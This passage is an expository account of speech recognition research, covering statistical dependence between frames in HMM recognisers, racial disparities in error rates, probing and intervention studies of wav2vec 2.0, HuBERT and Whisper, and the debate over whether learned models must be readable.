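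In *The Blame Game in Meeting Room ASR*, Parthasarathi, Chang and colleagues applied the same approach to recordings of meetings and reported the same pattern as in earlier results for the *Wall Street Journal* and Switchboard. They started with fully simulated speech, then rebuilt each test sentence from randomly chosen frames, then from stretches of frames in the same state, whole phones and whole words. Dependence between frames survives only within each piece, so longer pieces restore more of it.

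The meetings had microphones close to the speakers and others further away, so a recogniser trained on close recordings could be tested on distant recordings of the same speech.

| Test speech | Close microphone | Distant microphone | Trained on close, tested on distant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 1.4% | 1.8% | 43.0% |
| Random frames | 1.9% | 3.4% | 59.9% |
| Random state stretches | 9.6% | 23.2% | 75.8% |
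| Random phones | 21.4% | 45.5% | 80.6% |
| Random words | 37.6% | 63.5% | 80.6% |
| Real | 44.7% | 71.4% | 84.7% |

With close microphones, the error rate barely changes when real frames replace simulated ones, then rises fivefold when the frames within a state come from the same stretch of speech. Parthasarathi and colleagues emphasise this second step because it brings the largest proportional increase. But the largest increase in percentage points, from 21.4% to 37.6%, comes when randomly drawn words replace randomly drawn phones. Dependence between the sounds of a word therefore adds more errors than dependence within a state.

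This may reconcile the two diagnoses. If a speaker drops the t of "right", all the frames that the recogniser has to match to t will be unusual in the same way. For a model with a fixed dictionary, an unexpected pronunciation is therefore one source of dependence between frames. Shuffling individual frames breaks up such pronunciations, while using whole words preserves them. The experiments don't show how much of the dependence comes from pronunciation and how much from the speaker's voice or the room. Pronunciation varies more in telephone conversations than in sentences read from a newspaper, so it may have mattered more in the Dragon experiment.

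The last column shows a different fault. The recogniser got 43% of words wrong even when the speech satisfied both assumptions, because the distant microphone had changed the measurements for each sound. Adjusting the model's averages to the new recordings reduced the error rate to 15.4%, still far above 1.4%. Parthasarathi and colleagues estimate that in this condition the change in the measurements caused about as many errors as the dependence between frames. The final error rates alone, 71.4% and 84.7%, would have given little reason to suspect that a second fault had appeared.

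### Corrections that worked before anyone knew why

By 2010 engineers had been compensating for the dependence for many years, without always realising it. They raised the language model's probability to a power before multiplying it by the acoustic score, a step that is not in the recognition formula. Wegmann and Gillick routinely used a power of 16. In the example of the writer and the rider, raising the probability to the power 10 would exactly offset the ten copied frames and restore "writer".

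Changing the weight of the language model affects all sounds equally, but the dependence between frames is stronger in some sounds than in others. A long vowel may contribute many similar frames and outweigh a short consonant that contains better evidence, and the new weight cannot correct the balance between them.

Another correction was discriminative training, which, unlike Baum–Welch training, also makes competing words less probable. It reduced the simple recogniser's error rate on real speech from 18% to 12%. Engineers supposed that it compensated for one of the model's wrong assumptions, but they did not know which.

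Wegmann and Gillick found a clue by mistake when they applied discriminative training to speech generated from the model, where there should have been nothing to correct. To their astonishment, the error rate fell from 2.0% to 0.7%. They then realised that they had left the language model's power at 16 out of habit, although the right value was 1 because the generated frames were independent. With that value, the original model's error rate was 0.2%, and discriminative training left its parameters unchanged.

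The training had compensated for one wrong setting with thousands of small adjustments, mainly by moving each state's average away from the sounds it was supposed to represent. Wegmann, Gillick and Gillick (2012), in *Discriminative training for speech recognition is compensating for statistical dependence*, argue that on real speech it similarly compensates for the dependence between frames. If so, the averages in a recogniser trained this way are not reliable descriptions of its sounds. A phonetician who read them as typical spectra would be studying a mixture of English pronunciation and corrections for the model's mistaken treatment of frames as independent.

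### Project OUCH

In the early 2010s the International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley investigated these problems in a project called OUCH, for "Outing Unfortunate Characteristics of HMMs". Speech Technology's *ICSI Research Launches New Speech Recognition Project* quotes the project's leader, Nelson Morgan, as saying that engineers without a specific diagnosis faced "a hit-or-miss situation". In one part of the project, researchers tested the assumptions of the acoustic models, and in the other they surveyed people who worked on speech recognition.

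The researchers had also studied the assumptions under an earlier National Science Foundation grant. Their report on it, which Grantome reproduces, states that recognisers would make "virtually no errors" if real speech satisfied both assumptions, and that long-range dependence is the largest single source of errors.

*Ouch* (Cohen and Wegmann, 2013) presented the project's findings and the results of interviews with 85 people in the field. Most of those who identified a cause blamed either the acoustic models or the difficulty of language itself. The interviewees said they had tried almost everything to fix their systems. Cohen said many had tried correcting pronunciations in dictionaries or rules and found it a waste of time. MIT's SUMMIT, however, had gained a little from such rules.

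Finding the fault did not make it easy to correct. In the discussion after the talk, someone pointed out that researchers had already built models that score a whole phone at once and so avoid treating its frames as independent. These models had always performed worse when used on their own. Wegmann replied that nobody had a quantitative explanation for this, and added that neural networks had recently succeeded, twenty years after most people had given up on them.

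Bilmes (2004) had argued that hidden Markov models have no theoretical limit, provided they have enough states, flexible enough emission probabilities, and enough data and computing power. Extra states can record more about what came before, as Sabatini's four states did for the two preceding letters. On this view, a larger model could make up for the independence assumption that makes a particular model inadequate. Wegmann and Gillick's figures partly support him, because more sophisticated hidden Markov models reduced the error rate on their test from 18% to under 6%. They believed that most of the remaining errors came from dependence, but had not tested this.

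Neural networks did not immediately remove the assumption. Many recognisers of the 2010s used a network to estimate how well each frame fitted each state, then combined the results with a hidden Markov model. *On quantifying the quality of acoustic models in hybrid DNN-HMM ASR* explains that this second stage still assumed that the data for a state were independent of the other states.

### Error rates for Black and white Americans

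Outsiders who test a commercial recogniser usually cannot see its parameters. In 2020 Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on 19.8 hours of interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans, matching the two sets of recordings for the speakers' age and gender. On average, the recognisers got 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers, and all five did substantially worse for Black speakers.

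The average understates how often a transcript was useless. Stanford Engineering's *Automated speech recognition systems often misinterpret black speakers* reports that the recognisers got at least half the words wrong in over 20% of samples from Black speakers, but in fewer than 2% of samples from white speakers. Error rates were highest for Black men, and the gap was larger for people who used more African American English, a variety of English with its own regular patterns of pronunciation and grammar.

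Either of a recogniser's two main parts, the language model or the acoustic model, could have been responsible. In African American English a speaker may say "He a pastor", without "is", and a language model trained mostly on other varieties might give that sentence too low a probability. The acoustic model might instead give the speaker's pronunciation a low score, even when the language model gave the words a high probability.

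Koenecke and colleagues tested the first explanation by measuring perplexity, which is roughly the number of reasonable choices a language model has for the next word. According to a University of Washington presentation, perplexity was lower for the Black speakers' words, so those words were, if anything, easier to predict. This is evidence that the language models were not the cause, but it is not conclusive. The companies had not published their language models, so the researchers had to use other ones. A low average could also hide high perplexity for a few constructions, such as the missing "is".

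For the second, stronger comparison, the researchers picked out phrases that Black and white speakers had both said, word for word. The language model's term in the recognition formula, P(W), depends only on the words, so it should be the same for both speakers, apart from any influence of the surrounding speech. The racial gap was just as large for these phrases, so Koenecke and colleagues traced it to the acoustic models.

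They could draw this conclusion without seeing inside any of the recognisers because, like Wegmann and Gillick with their shuffled frames, they held one possible cause constant and checked whether the errors remained. But the comparison shows only that something about the sound was responsible, not which pronunciations caused the errors.

Something other than pronunciation may have caused the gap. The Black and white speakers came from different collections of interviews, made in different places. *Reexamining Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Performance*, a later paper, calls this problem "confounding by provenance", meaning that differences between the collections can look like differences between the groups. The meeting recordings show how much a change of microphone can matter. It is therefore unclear how much of the gap came from dialect, although the higher error rates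 for speakers who used more African American English suggest that dialect played some part.

### Attempts to reduce the gap

If a written rule had caused the errors, engineers could have changed it. For example, an engineer whose recogniser missed "desk" when a speaker said "des" could add a rule that makes the final k optional. But no one at the five companies is known to have written a rule that disfavoured Black speakers, so there was no such rule to delete. Koenecke suspected that all five systems shared a flaw, and the researchers mainly recommended training on more varied speech, including African American English.

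Other researchers have trained recognisers specifically for the dialect. Some have also tested networks that first learn from large amounts of untranscribed speech, which is much easier to collect than transcribed speech. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025) cites work of both kinds, including *Self-supervised Speech Representations Still Struggle with African American Vernacular English*.

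Error rates on this dialect can still be high. *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (2026), published in November 2026, gives results for five openly available recognisers on conversational speech:

| Family of recognisers | Word error rate, smaller version | Word error rate, larger version |
|---|---|---|
| Kaldi GigaSpeech | 56.4% (S) | 55.3% (L) |
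| wav2vec 2.0 | 47.9% (base) | 42.1% (large) |
| Whisper | 28.5% (tiny.en) | not tested |

The two Kaldi systems have error rates of 16–23% on the speech collection their developers built them for. The gap between that range and 55% is not a measure of racial disparity, because the recordings also differ in other ways, such as how casually people are talking. These figures also do not represent the best recognisers available in 2026. The Whisper model, Tiny, has fewer parameters than any of the others.

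The results suggest that more diverse training data might help. The larger Kaldi system improved on the smaller one by only 1.1 percentage points. Whisper did much better than either, which the paper attributes to its far larger and more diverse training data. This fits Koenecke's recommendation, but Whisper also has a different design, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data. A cleaner test would train the same model twice on equal amounts of speech, with more of this dialect in one of the runs.

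The same paper also examines whether two features of African American English, the loss of a consonant from a final cluster (as in "des") and the missing "is", cause more errors together than their separate effects would predict. If they do, the errors cannot be divided neatly between sound and grammar. That division is in any case harder to make in a system like Whisper, where a single network serves as both the acoustic model and the language model. Comparing identical phrases can still show that the sound matters, but there is no separate acoustic model to retrain. Researchers have to examine the network's internal activity to find out where it represents the missing consonant, as *Layer-wise Probing of wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper for Consonant Cluster Reduction* (2026) sets out to do.

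## Neural recognisers: the search for phonemes, a pronunciation rule and the causes of errors

If a hidden Markov model missed the k of "desk", an engineer could start by examining the states for k. A neural recogniser has no parts assigned to particular sounds in advance. It turns a recording into long lists of numbers, and training determines what each number responds to.

Most published research on how these recognisers work internally concerns three networks that anyone can download. One of them, wav2vec 2.0 (2020), divides a recording into frames 20 milliseconds apart. Its smaller version represents each frame as a list of 768 numbers, which twelve successive layers of calculation revise. When a layer revises the list for one frame, it can draw on all the other frames. One second of speech therefore produces about 460,000 numbers (50 frames × 768 numbers × 12 layers), which researchers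 call the network's activity.

*Perception of Phonological Assimilation by Neural Speech Recognition Models* (Pouw, de Heer Kloots and colleagues, 2024) describes two rounds of training. In the first, the network trains on 960 hours of read speech without transcripts, and learns to pick the right sound for each hidden frame from a set of candidates. In the second, it uses transcripts to learn to give each frame a letter. A last step merges repeated letters, since most sounds last for several frames.

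HuBERT has the same layout but predicts which group of similar sounds each hidden frame belongs to. Tanibata, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When and Where Self-Supervised Speech Models Learn Phonemes and Prosodic Cues*, explain that the groups first come from simple measurements of the sound. A second network then learns from scratch, using groups based on the activity of the first network's sixth layer. OpenAI's Whisper learned from 680,000 hours of recordings and transcripts collected from the internet. Its encoder processes the sound, and its decoder writes the text piece by piece, basing each piece partly on what it has already written. None of the three networks receives a list of phonemes, and each uses the same parameters for every sound.

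### Probing for phonemes

Researchers look for phonemes in such a network by training probes, which are simple classifiers that name the phone in each frame from the activity of one layer. They get this activity by running labelled recordings through the network without changing it. If a probe succeeds on speakers it was not trained on, that layer contains enough information to identify the phone.

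Tanibata and colleagues trained wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT from scratch, saved copies during training and probed every layer of each copy, using TIMIT's hand-labelled phones. Their score, from 0 to 1, combines the share of a phone's frames that the probe finds with the share of its answers that are right, and gives all 38 phones equal weight. After 100 training steps, the best layer of each network scored about 0.18. By the end of training, wav2vec 2.0 reached 0.83 in its eighth layer and HuBERT 0.76 in its ninth. Scores were lower in the layers after these, falling to 0.69 in wav2vec 2.0's last layer.

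A high score can be misleading, because a powerful probe might learn to recognise phones from any detailed description of a sound. The low scores after 100 steps are evidence against this, since the probe was just as powerful then. As a second control, Tanibata and colleagues repeated the HuBERT test with a weaker probe that can only compute weighted sums, and the same layers scored best.

The early copies also show which results depend little on training. A probe for the boundaries between phones scored 0.65 to 0.68 after 100 training steps and 0.76 to 0.79 at the end of training. Boundaries often coincide with abrupt changes in the sound, so finding them in a network's activity is poor evidence that it has learned any phonology.

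The best layer for phones depends on the training task. Even after the same number of training steps, it was the fifth in the first HuBERT network and the ninth in the second, and the two differed only in the groups they had to predict. *What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?* (2025) likewise finds that phone information peaks at different depths in different kinds of network. It also suggests that information about words is more useful than information about phones for Whisper, which predicts pieces of written words.

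These probes give clearer evidence of phones than of phonemes. The standard reduced set of TIMIT labels separates the tap in "water" from the t in "tea", so a probe scores well by telling apart two forms of one phoneme. *Probing self-supervised speech models for phonetic and phonemic information* (2023) points out that earlier work had neglected the distinction between phones and phonemes. To show that a network has the phoneme /t/, researchers would have to find something in its activity that the tap and the full t share and that d lacks.

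### Information that goes unused

Even a perfect probe does not show that the network uses what the probe finds. Whisper sometimes writes fluent sentences for recordings that contain only noise. In *Beyond Transcription*, Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025) collected 400 recordings of speech and 400 of other sounds, concentrating on sounds that Whisper had turned into coherent words, and probed the decoder at the end of each transcript. In layers 10 to 28, the probe separated the two kinds perfectly, yet the decoder had still written sentences for the noise. However, because the probe examined the decoder's activity after the last word, it may partly have recognised the sort of text that Whisper invents.

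Information in a network's activity may have no effect on its output. *ACES* (2026) found directions in wav2vec 2.0's activity that revealed a speaker's accent, but removing them did not shrink the gap in error rates between accents. Either those directions had not caused the gap, or the network held the same information elsewhere.

Information can also affect the output too weakly. *Represented but Ignored* (2026) found that the late layers of language models that accept sound contained more information about tone and emphasis than the models' answers expressed. When the experimenters strengthened this signal by adding to the models' internal activity, the answers changed accordingly, so the signal was connected to the answers.

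Both studies used interventions, changing part of the activity and observing the output. *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain* (2026) describes an especially strict intervention for networks that repeat phoneme sequences. The experimenter edits the encoder's activity as though one phoneme had been different, then checks whether the unchanged decoder produces exactly the new sequence.

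### Adding voice to a p

A probe can find phones without revealing how the network arranges them. Phonologists describe b as p plus voicing, the vibration of the vocal folds, and d as t plus voicing. Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *[b] = [d]*, tested whether the same arithmetic works on a network's activity:

activity for b ≈ activity for p + (activity for d − activity for t)

In an invented example with two numbers per sound, t is (1, 0), d is (1, 2) and p is (4, 1). Subtracting t from d gives (0, 2). Adding that to p gives (4, 3), which should be close to the activity for b.

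They tested 236 such sets of four phones from TIMIT. A set passed if the calculated sound was closer to real examples of the target than a random other phone was, though not as close as another example of the target itself. In HuBERT's last layer, 94% of the sets passed. The figure was 92% for WavLM, a related network, and 61% for a middle layer of wav2vec 2.0. With ordinary measurements of the sound, at most 19% passed. The criterion is fairly lenient, because a random phone is usually much less like b than p is.

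The results of a test on 95 other languages are harder to explain away. All the networks had learned only from English, and about two-thirds of the 468 sets included a phone that English lacks. WavLM still passed 93%, although HuBERT fell to 45% and wav2vec 2.0 to 39%.

Choi and colleagues also made the directions audible by training a separate program to turn WavLM's activity back into sound, then adding a direction to that activity at different strengths. Adding more of the voicing direction to a b made voicing start earlier. Adding lip rounding to the vowel of "see" lowered its resonances, as rounding does in speech, even though English has no rounded version of that vowel. All eight features they measured changed the sound in the direction that phonetics predicts.

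This is the best evidence that such networks develop something like a phonologist's features without being given any. The experiment doesn't show whether a recogniser relies on these directions when it chooses a letter, because the output was sound from an added program. Choi and colleagues also caution that the directions may reflect consistent phonetic differences rather than the features of phonological theory. The directions are useful either way, since *Phone Segmentation and Recognition through Phonological Activation Mapping* (2026) uses them to divide recordings into phones and name them.

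### Thousands of separate features

Choi and colleagues started from features that phonologists had already named, but a sparse autoencoder looks for features without a predefined set. It is a second, smaller network that rewrites each frame's activity as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of which must be zero, and then reconstructs the original activity from that list. Each number in the original activity responds to several things, and researchers hope that each number in the longer list will respond to one recognisable thing.

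In *AudioSAE*, Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on HuBERT and the small version of Whisper. They expanded the 768 numbers in each layer to 6,144 features, with about 50 active at a time. Some features responded to laughter, whispering or the start of speech, and others were active mostly during one phoneme. At least one active feature had the right phoneme label in 92% of frames for Whisper and 89% for HuBERT, but this measure is lenient because dozens of features are active at once.

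An attempt to erase one letter shows more clearly how separate the features are. Using recordings of people saying the names of letters, the researchers switched off the features that best distinguished "A", starting with the most useful. Removing "A" almost completely took 1,152 features, or 19% of the total. The other vowels remained recognisable until more than 27% were switched off, so the features do separate the letters to some extent. But adjusting even fifty features would not be enough to correct how the network handles "A".

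The features also vary between training runs. Aparin and colleagues trained two autoencoders on the same HuBERT activity from different random starts and counted how many features in one had a close match in the other. The share was 70% in the tenth layer and 7% in the first. Between HuBERT and Whisper, about 3% of features matched in the last layer. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), which did not study speech, found that features without a match have little individual effect, but that together they occupy much the same region of the activity in every run. A feature that a reader names may therefore be an accident of one training run, as a surplus state in a Markov model may be.

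### "Green boat" and "greem boat"

A phonological rule has a condition as well as categories, and Pouw and colleagues tested whether wav2vec 2.0 had learned such a condition. In connected speech, "green boat" can sound like "greem boat", much as "in-" plus "possible" becomes "impossible". This change, called place assimilation, affects n, t and d before consonants made with the lips or at the back of the mouth. Listeners usually still hear "green". A recogniser that followed the rule would interpret m as n before b or p, but not before s, which cannot cause the change.

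Pouw and colleagues used recordings from an earlier study of human listeners, in which an American speaker had deliberately pronounced the changed consonant in full, leaving no trace of the original. Each of 16 words occurred in three settings. The change is viable in "cleam pan", because a p can cause it, and unviable in "cleam spoon". "Clean fork" was the control. Each pair appeared in three sentences, which gave 48 recordings for each setting. A network that only replaced non-words with the nearest real word would write "clean" as often before "spoon" as before "pan".

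In the transcriptions that Pouw and colleagues print, the network restored the original consonant in 36 of the 48 viable recordings (75%) and 19 of the 48 unviable ones (40%). The following sound clearly affects whether the network restores the consonant, but the rule is a mediocre description of the network, correctly predicting the outcome for 65 of the 96 altered recordings.

The exceptions mostly depend on the particular words. The network wrote "clean spoon", "own choice" and "green chair" every time, although the rule does not allow the change before those consonants. It never restored "tan belt" or "sad ballet", where the rule does allow the change. This is partly because the network tended to restore word pairs that were more common in its training transcripts. But it got "mad brother" right even though the phrase never appeared in training, and wrote "greak match" in two of three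 sentences despite 40 occurrences of "great match".

Knowledge of words also affects whether the network restores the original consonant. In a second experiment, the changed form was itself a word, as in "a quick rum picks you up", where the speaker could have meant "run". The network restored the consonant much less often, and the following sound made less difference. A preceding sentence about starting the day with a burst of activity, which makes "run" more likely, had no effect, although it helps human listeners. Whisper, which Pouw and colleagues tried briefly, restored consonants more often than wav2vec 2.0, but the preceding sentence had no effect on it either.

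### Finding the cue inside the network

Pouw and colleagues next trained probes on ordinary speech from TIMIT to tell n from m in each layer. When the network wrote "cleam", the probes found m in every layer. When it wrote "clean" for the same sound, they found m in the early and middle layers and n in the later ones. The network seems to represent the sound that was spoken first and the intended consonant later.

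A simpler explanation is that the last layers only reflect the letter the network is about to output. This is less likely because the version of wav2vec 2.0 that had never been trained on letters showed a similar pattern, except in its final layers. The probes still could not show which part of the context caused the change.

The researchers used interventions for this. In one of the sentences, the network transcribed "thim packet" as "thin packet" but left "thim leaflet" unchanged. They ran "thim leaflet" through the network again, replacing one component's output with what that component had produced for "thim packet".

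In the first five layers, replacing the activity for the l of "leaflet" with the activity around the p of "packet" was enough to turn "thim" into "thin". Using the whole word "packet" worked no better, and a single frame was not enough. In later layers, the replacement worked only within "thim" itself, which suggests that the information about the p had already reached that word. Two attention heads, components that carry information between frames, seemed to have moved it.

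The intervention shows that the neighbouring consonant caused the correction, so the network had not merely memorised the phrase. This is one reason to call what it learned a rule. But the researchers examined only a few pairs this closely, and the important attention heads varied from pair to pair. They did not find a single mechanism that treats n, t and d alike, as a general phonological rule would. Given this and the exceptions for individual words, it is more accurate to say that the network has learned a tendency that is triggered by the right consonants.

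It would also be hard to correct. Pouw and colleagues' experiment identifies layers and components that matter for "thin packet", but not a setting that would make the network write "sad ballet" for "sab ballet".

### A pattern that links "dogs", "runs" and "besides"

The most serious evidence against finding linguists' rules inside these networks concerns the English ending -s, which sounds like z in "dogs", s in "cats" and "iz" in "dishes". The preceding sound determines the pronunciation, both in plural nouns and in verbs such as "runs" and "jumps". A linguist would describe this with two endings, one for plural nouns and one for verbs, and a single rule that gives both their sounds.

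In *Emergent morpho-phonological representations in self-supervised speech models* (2025), Gauthier, Breiss and colleagues looked for these parts in wav2vec 2.0. They focused on the aspects of its activity that best distinguish words. Then they took the difference between "daughter" and "daughters", added it to "lip", and checked how close the result was to "lips" among 334,008 recorded words.

The arithmetic worked well, even though "daughters" ends in a z sound and "lips" in an s sound. It also worked from nouns to verbs, with only a small loss of accuracy, and even for false matches such as "beside" and "besides", where the final sound is neither a plural nor a verb ending. But the choice between s and z still mattered. Given "bay", the arithmetic favoured "bays", which ends in z as the rule requires, over "base", which ends in s.

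Gauthier and colleagues conclude that the network's activity tracks a regular relationship between pairs of words and does not directly track phonological or morphological units. A linguist's rule would predict much of this behaviour, but nothing separate in this part of the activity would correspond to the rule's terms, such as "plural".

The raw activity of wav2vec 2.0 was more sensitive to both the grammatical category and the exact sound, so the network contains those distinctions. They disappear mainly when one keeps only the information that helps tell words apart. Gauthier and colleagues also did not intervene on this activity, so their result shows how it is arranged but not how a recogniser uses it.

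### When context overrides the sound

Errors are a more practical test of whether anyone can read a network. Glazer and colleagues first checked whether Whisper's activity reveals that a transcript is bad. A probe on the decoder's 22nd layer told error-free transcripts from those with the most errors 93% of the time for audiobooks and 88% for a more varied collection. For Qwen2-Audio, which combines Whisper's encoder with a large language model, the best figures were 70% and 84%. Such a probe could warn users about a bad transcript without showing what went wrong, though a single wrong word would be harder to detect than the extremes it was tested on.

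They then studied one kind of error in detail, using a synthetic voice to make 700 sentences in which the spoken word was unexpected and a similar-sounding word would have fitted better. In one, the voice said "white lice" where a listener would expect "white rice". Whisper wrote the expected word in 153 of the sentences and Qwen2-Audio in 251.

To find the cause, they replaced the activity of one component at a time with its activity for white noise, and checked whether the recogniser then output the word that was spoken.

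| | Whisper | Qwen2-Audio |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caused by context | 153 | 251 |
| Spoken word restored | 136 (89%) | 176 (70%) |
| Restored by a change in the encoder | 130 (85%) | 171 (68%) |
| Restored by a change in the decoder | 126 (82%) | 147 (59%) |

The figures for the encoder are surprising because engineers usually assume that the encoder handles sound and the decoder supplies expectations about words, much as the acoustic model and the language model did in older recognisers. Glazer and colleagues conclude that Whisper's encoder also contains expectations about meaning. In a separate test, probes on its last layer distinguished spoken words from different categories, such as fruits and clothing, with an average accuracy of 86%. That result is less direct evidence, because words in a category can also sound alike. Countries were the easiest category to identify, and many of their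 names end in "-ia" or "-land".

The interventions show that the altered components contributed to the wrong word, but they are weaker evidence of what those components contain. White noise disrupts a component in many ways at once, and with so many components to try, some changes may have restored the correct word by chance. Glazer and colleagues also do not report how often the same changes would have introduced errors into sentences that Whisper had transcribed correctly, so it is unclear whether the changes could be used to correct Whisper's mistakes.

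### Repetition loops

Whisper sometimes gets stuck in a loop. If a speaker says "hey" ten times, it may write the word hundreds of times. Glazer and colleagues collected 102 English and Japanese recordings that tended to cause such loops, then altered each kind of component in the decoder's 32 layers.

Only cross-attention, the part of the decoder that draws on the encoder's output, made a difference. Replacing its activity in layer 23 with activity from a recording that had caused no loop stopped the repetition in 76% of cases, and layer 18 accounted for another 13%. Within layer 18, most of the effect came from one of the decoder's 640 cross-attention heads. Changing that head alone reduced repetition by 78%.

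This is much more specific than anything the probes found, and it identifies a cause of the loops, since changing the component changed the output. Glazer and colleagues suggest that engineers could adjust these components without harming ordinary transcription, but they did not measure that. The head probably has some use in normal speech, so the suggestion should be tested on recordings that cause no loops.

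### Side effects of suppressing invented text

Researchers have measured the side effects of trying to correct another Whisper fault, and some are severe. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Whisper from inventing text when the input is noise. They attribute the fault partly to training data in which music or silence could be paired with unrelated text.

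They used a sparse autoencoder to find the 10 or 25 features that best predicted the fault, and shifted them in the opposite direction while Whisper ran. They counted a noise recording as a failure if Whisper's own checks accepted it as speech. The table shows the effect on noise and on three collections of real speech.

| Version of Whisper | Layers changed | Noise accepted as speech | English errors, clear speech | English errors, harder speech | Chinese errors |
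|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | None | 72.6% | 3.5% | 10.3% | 27.0% |
| Small | Last | 14.1% | 4.5% | 11.3% | 93.0% |
| Large | None | 86.9% | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |
| Large | Last | 29.0% | 2.4% | 4.9% | 39.3% |
| Large | Last and 26th | 27.3% | 3.7% | 7.6% | 66.2% |

(The English figures are word error rates. The Chinese ones count wrong characters.)

For English, changing only the last layer of the large version looks worthwhile, because it prevents about two-thirds of the failures and adds few errors. Changing a second layer as well prevents hardly any more failures and nearly doubles the original error rate on harder speech. For Chinese, all three changes make recognition much worse. Aparin and colleagues attribute this partly to the autoencoder, which they had not trained on Chinese speech, so that just passing the activity through it distorts the sounds.

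The same shift in the small version's first layer reduced the failures to 0.9%, the lowest rate of any correction, but raised the word error rate on clear English speech to 124%. Earlier researchers had built Calm-Whisper by identifying the attention heads most responsible for invented text and retraining only those. On one collection of city noises, this reduced failures from 96% to 16%, while the error rate on clear English speech rose only from 2.1% to 2.2%.

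### The wrong language's sounds

The best-supported case of tracing and correcting an error involves people who switch languages mid-sentence. In *Phonological Interference in Multilingual Speech Models*, Yanuka, Giryes and Alper (2026) studied two recognisers that write phonemes instead of words, and one network that turns phonemes into speech. When the English word "right" follows mostly French words, a recogniser may write a French r, even though it transcribed the English r correctly when the English words stood alone.

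Yanuka and colleagues suspected that the networks estimate one language for the whole recording and apply its sounds throughout. They therefore counted the phonemes found in only one of the two languages separately from those found in both, since a general loss of accuracy would affect both groups equally. With the languages combined, the three networks missed between 32% and 79% of the unshared phonemes they had previously got right, and far fewer of the shared ones.

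A probe for language supported this explanation. When a second language was present, the evidence for a passage's own language weakened, even though the sound of the passage had not changed. To test whether this caused the errors, the researchers calculated the average activity for each of 16 languages. The differences between these averages spanned 15 directions, less than 2% of the dimensions of the activity. The researchers then took recordings in a single language and replaced only the activity in these directions with the average for another language.

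The recognisers lost 86% to 88% of the phonemes found only in the original language and began to output phonemes found only in the second. Shared phonemes were affected much less. Moving the activity by the same amount in random directions changed almost nothing. Shifting it towards a third language removed the original language's phonemes but did not produce those of the second, so the effect depended on the chosen language and was not just damage.

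To address this cause, the researchers recalculated the language part of the activity at each point in the recording, using a short stretch of sound around that point, and left the rest unchanged. This removed between 34% and 69% of the interference, without retraining or anyone specifying the languages. The two recognisers' error rates on single-language speech stayed essentially the same.

A person can therefore find this regularity in the network, predict what happens when it changes, and partly repair the error it causes. But it is coarse, because it selects a language's whole set of sounds at once. An engineer could use it to stop French from spreading into an English word, but not to change how the network handles r within French.

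## The dispute over whether a learned model's rules need to be readable

Yanuka and colleagues could switch a recogniser from one language's sounds to another's without finding out how it handles r. That may satisfy an engineer who wants fewer errors, but a linguist who wants to know how French speakers pronounce r learns very little from it. People were already arguing about these two aims before anyone built a Markov recogniser.

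### Pierce's complaint about experiments

In 1969 John Pierce of Bell Laboratories published a letter, "Whither Speech Recognition?" Furui (2015), a Japanese commentary with the same title, summarises his argument. Pierce argued that listeners hear little of what a speaker says and supply the rest from memory. On a noisy train, for example, a native speaker of English can follow a conversation that a fluent foreigner cannot. A general recogniser would therefore need a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of the language. Pierce added that researchers had spent a great deal of money without gaining any basic, clear or certain knowledge, because they were having experiences rather than doing experiments. Bell Labs stopped its research on speech recognition for several years.

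Furui notes that Pierce was writing about the improvised systems of the 1950s and 1960s, before hidden Markov models. A blog post, *Pierce's harsh criticism*, quotes his charge that the systems' builders relied on "untested rules, schemes, or information". His complaint therefore applies as much to unchecked hand-written rules as to statistics that nobody understands.

Pierce was right that speech recognition depends heavily on expectations. At IBM, Peter Brown and Robert Mercer's group built a spelling corrector from a language model trained on Canadian parliamentary debates. In Brown and Mercer's talk *Oh, yes, everything's right on schedule, Fred* (2013), Brown recalls a colleague typing gibberish into it. The program produced "Politics costs Canada more than bear hunting". The input had no meaning, but the language model could still supply plausible English.

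The same story shows where Pierce's forecast went wrong. Simple word counts provided many of the expectations a recogniser needs, without anything like a native speaker's intelligence. Whisper's builders did not have to explain what a native speaker knows before they built it, though a recogniser that accurate has arguably learned much of that knowledge.

Pierce's complaint about experiments has held up better. According to Liberman's obituary *Fred Jelinek* (2010), Jelinek's most important contribution was to help establish competitive evaluation, in which researchers compare algorithms. This replaced impressions with error rates, but a ranking doesn't explain why one recogniser beats another. Discriminative training had been reducing errors for years before Wegmann and Gillick worked out what it was probably compensating for. Engineers can make progress without an explanation, but Pierce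 was right that they may not gain one by making progress.

### Chomsky and Norvig on explaining language

The linguist Noam Chomsky's objection would stand even if recognisers made no mistakes. At a symposium at MIT in 2011, he criticised researchers who define success as "approximating unanalyzed data". In his view, linguistics should find the principles behind what speakers know, and recorded speech can serve only as evidence for them. A recogniser that predicts every tap in "water" and every full t in "attack" has reproduced a pattern that a linguist would still have to explain.

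Peter Norvig, then Google's director of research, replied in the essay *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*. He argues that a speaker already knows what they mean, so one could perhaps describe speaking without probabilities, but a listener receives a noisy, ambiguous signal and must infer what the speaker most likely meant. Norvig concludes that interpreting speech is inherently probabilistic, and that a model without probabilities leaves out some of the facts.

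This is a good argument for using probabilities, but it doesn't settle whether a model has to be readable. Tajchman and colleagues' table, in which the tap rule applies 87% of the time, is both probabilistic and easy to read. Wav2vec 2.0 is much harder to read, but not because it uses probabilities.

Some of Chomsky's older arguments concern what a model can represent. "I never, ever, ever fiddle" is grammatical and "I never, ever, ever fiddles" is not, however many times "ever" is repeated. If a Markov chain looks back a fixed number of words, enough repetitions will put the subject out of its range. Norvig accepts this, but points out that the argument rules out only such chains. A hidden Markov model could have one "ever" state for sentences that begin with "I" and another for those that begin with "she", each leading to the right verb form.

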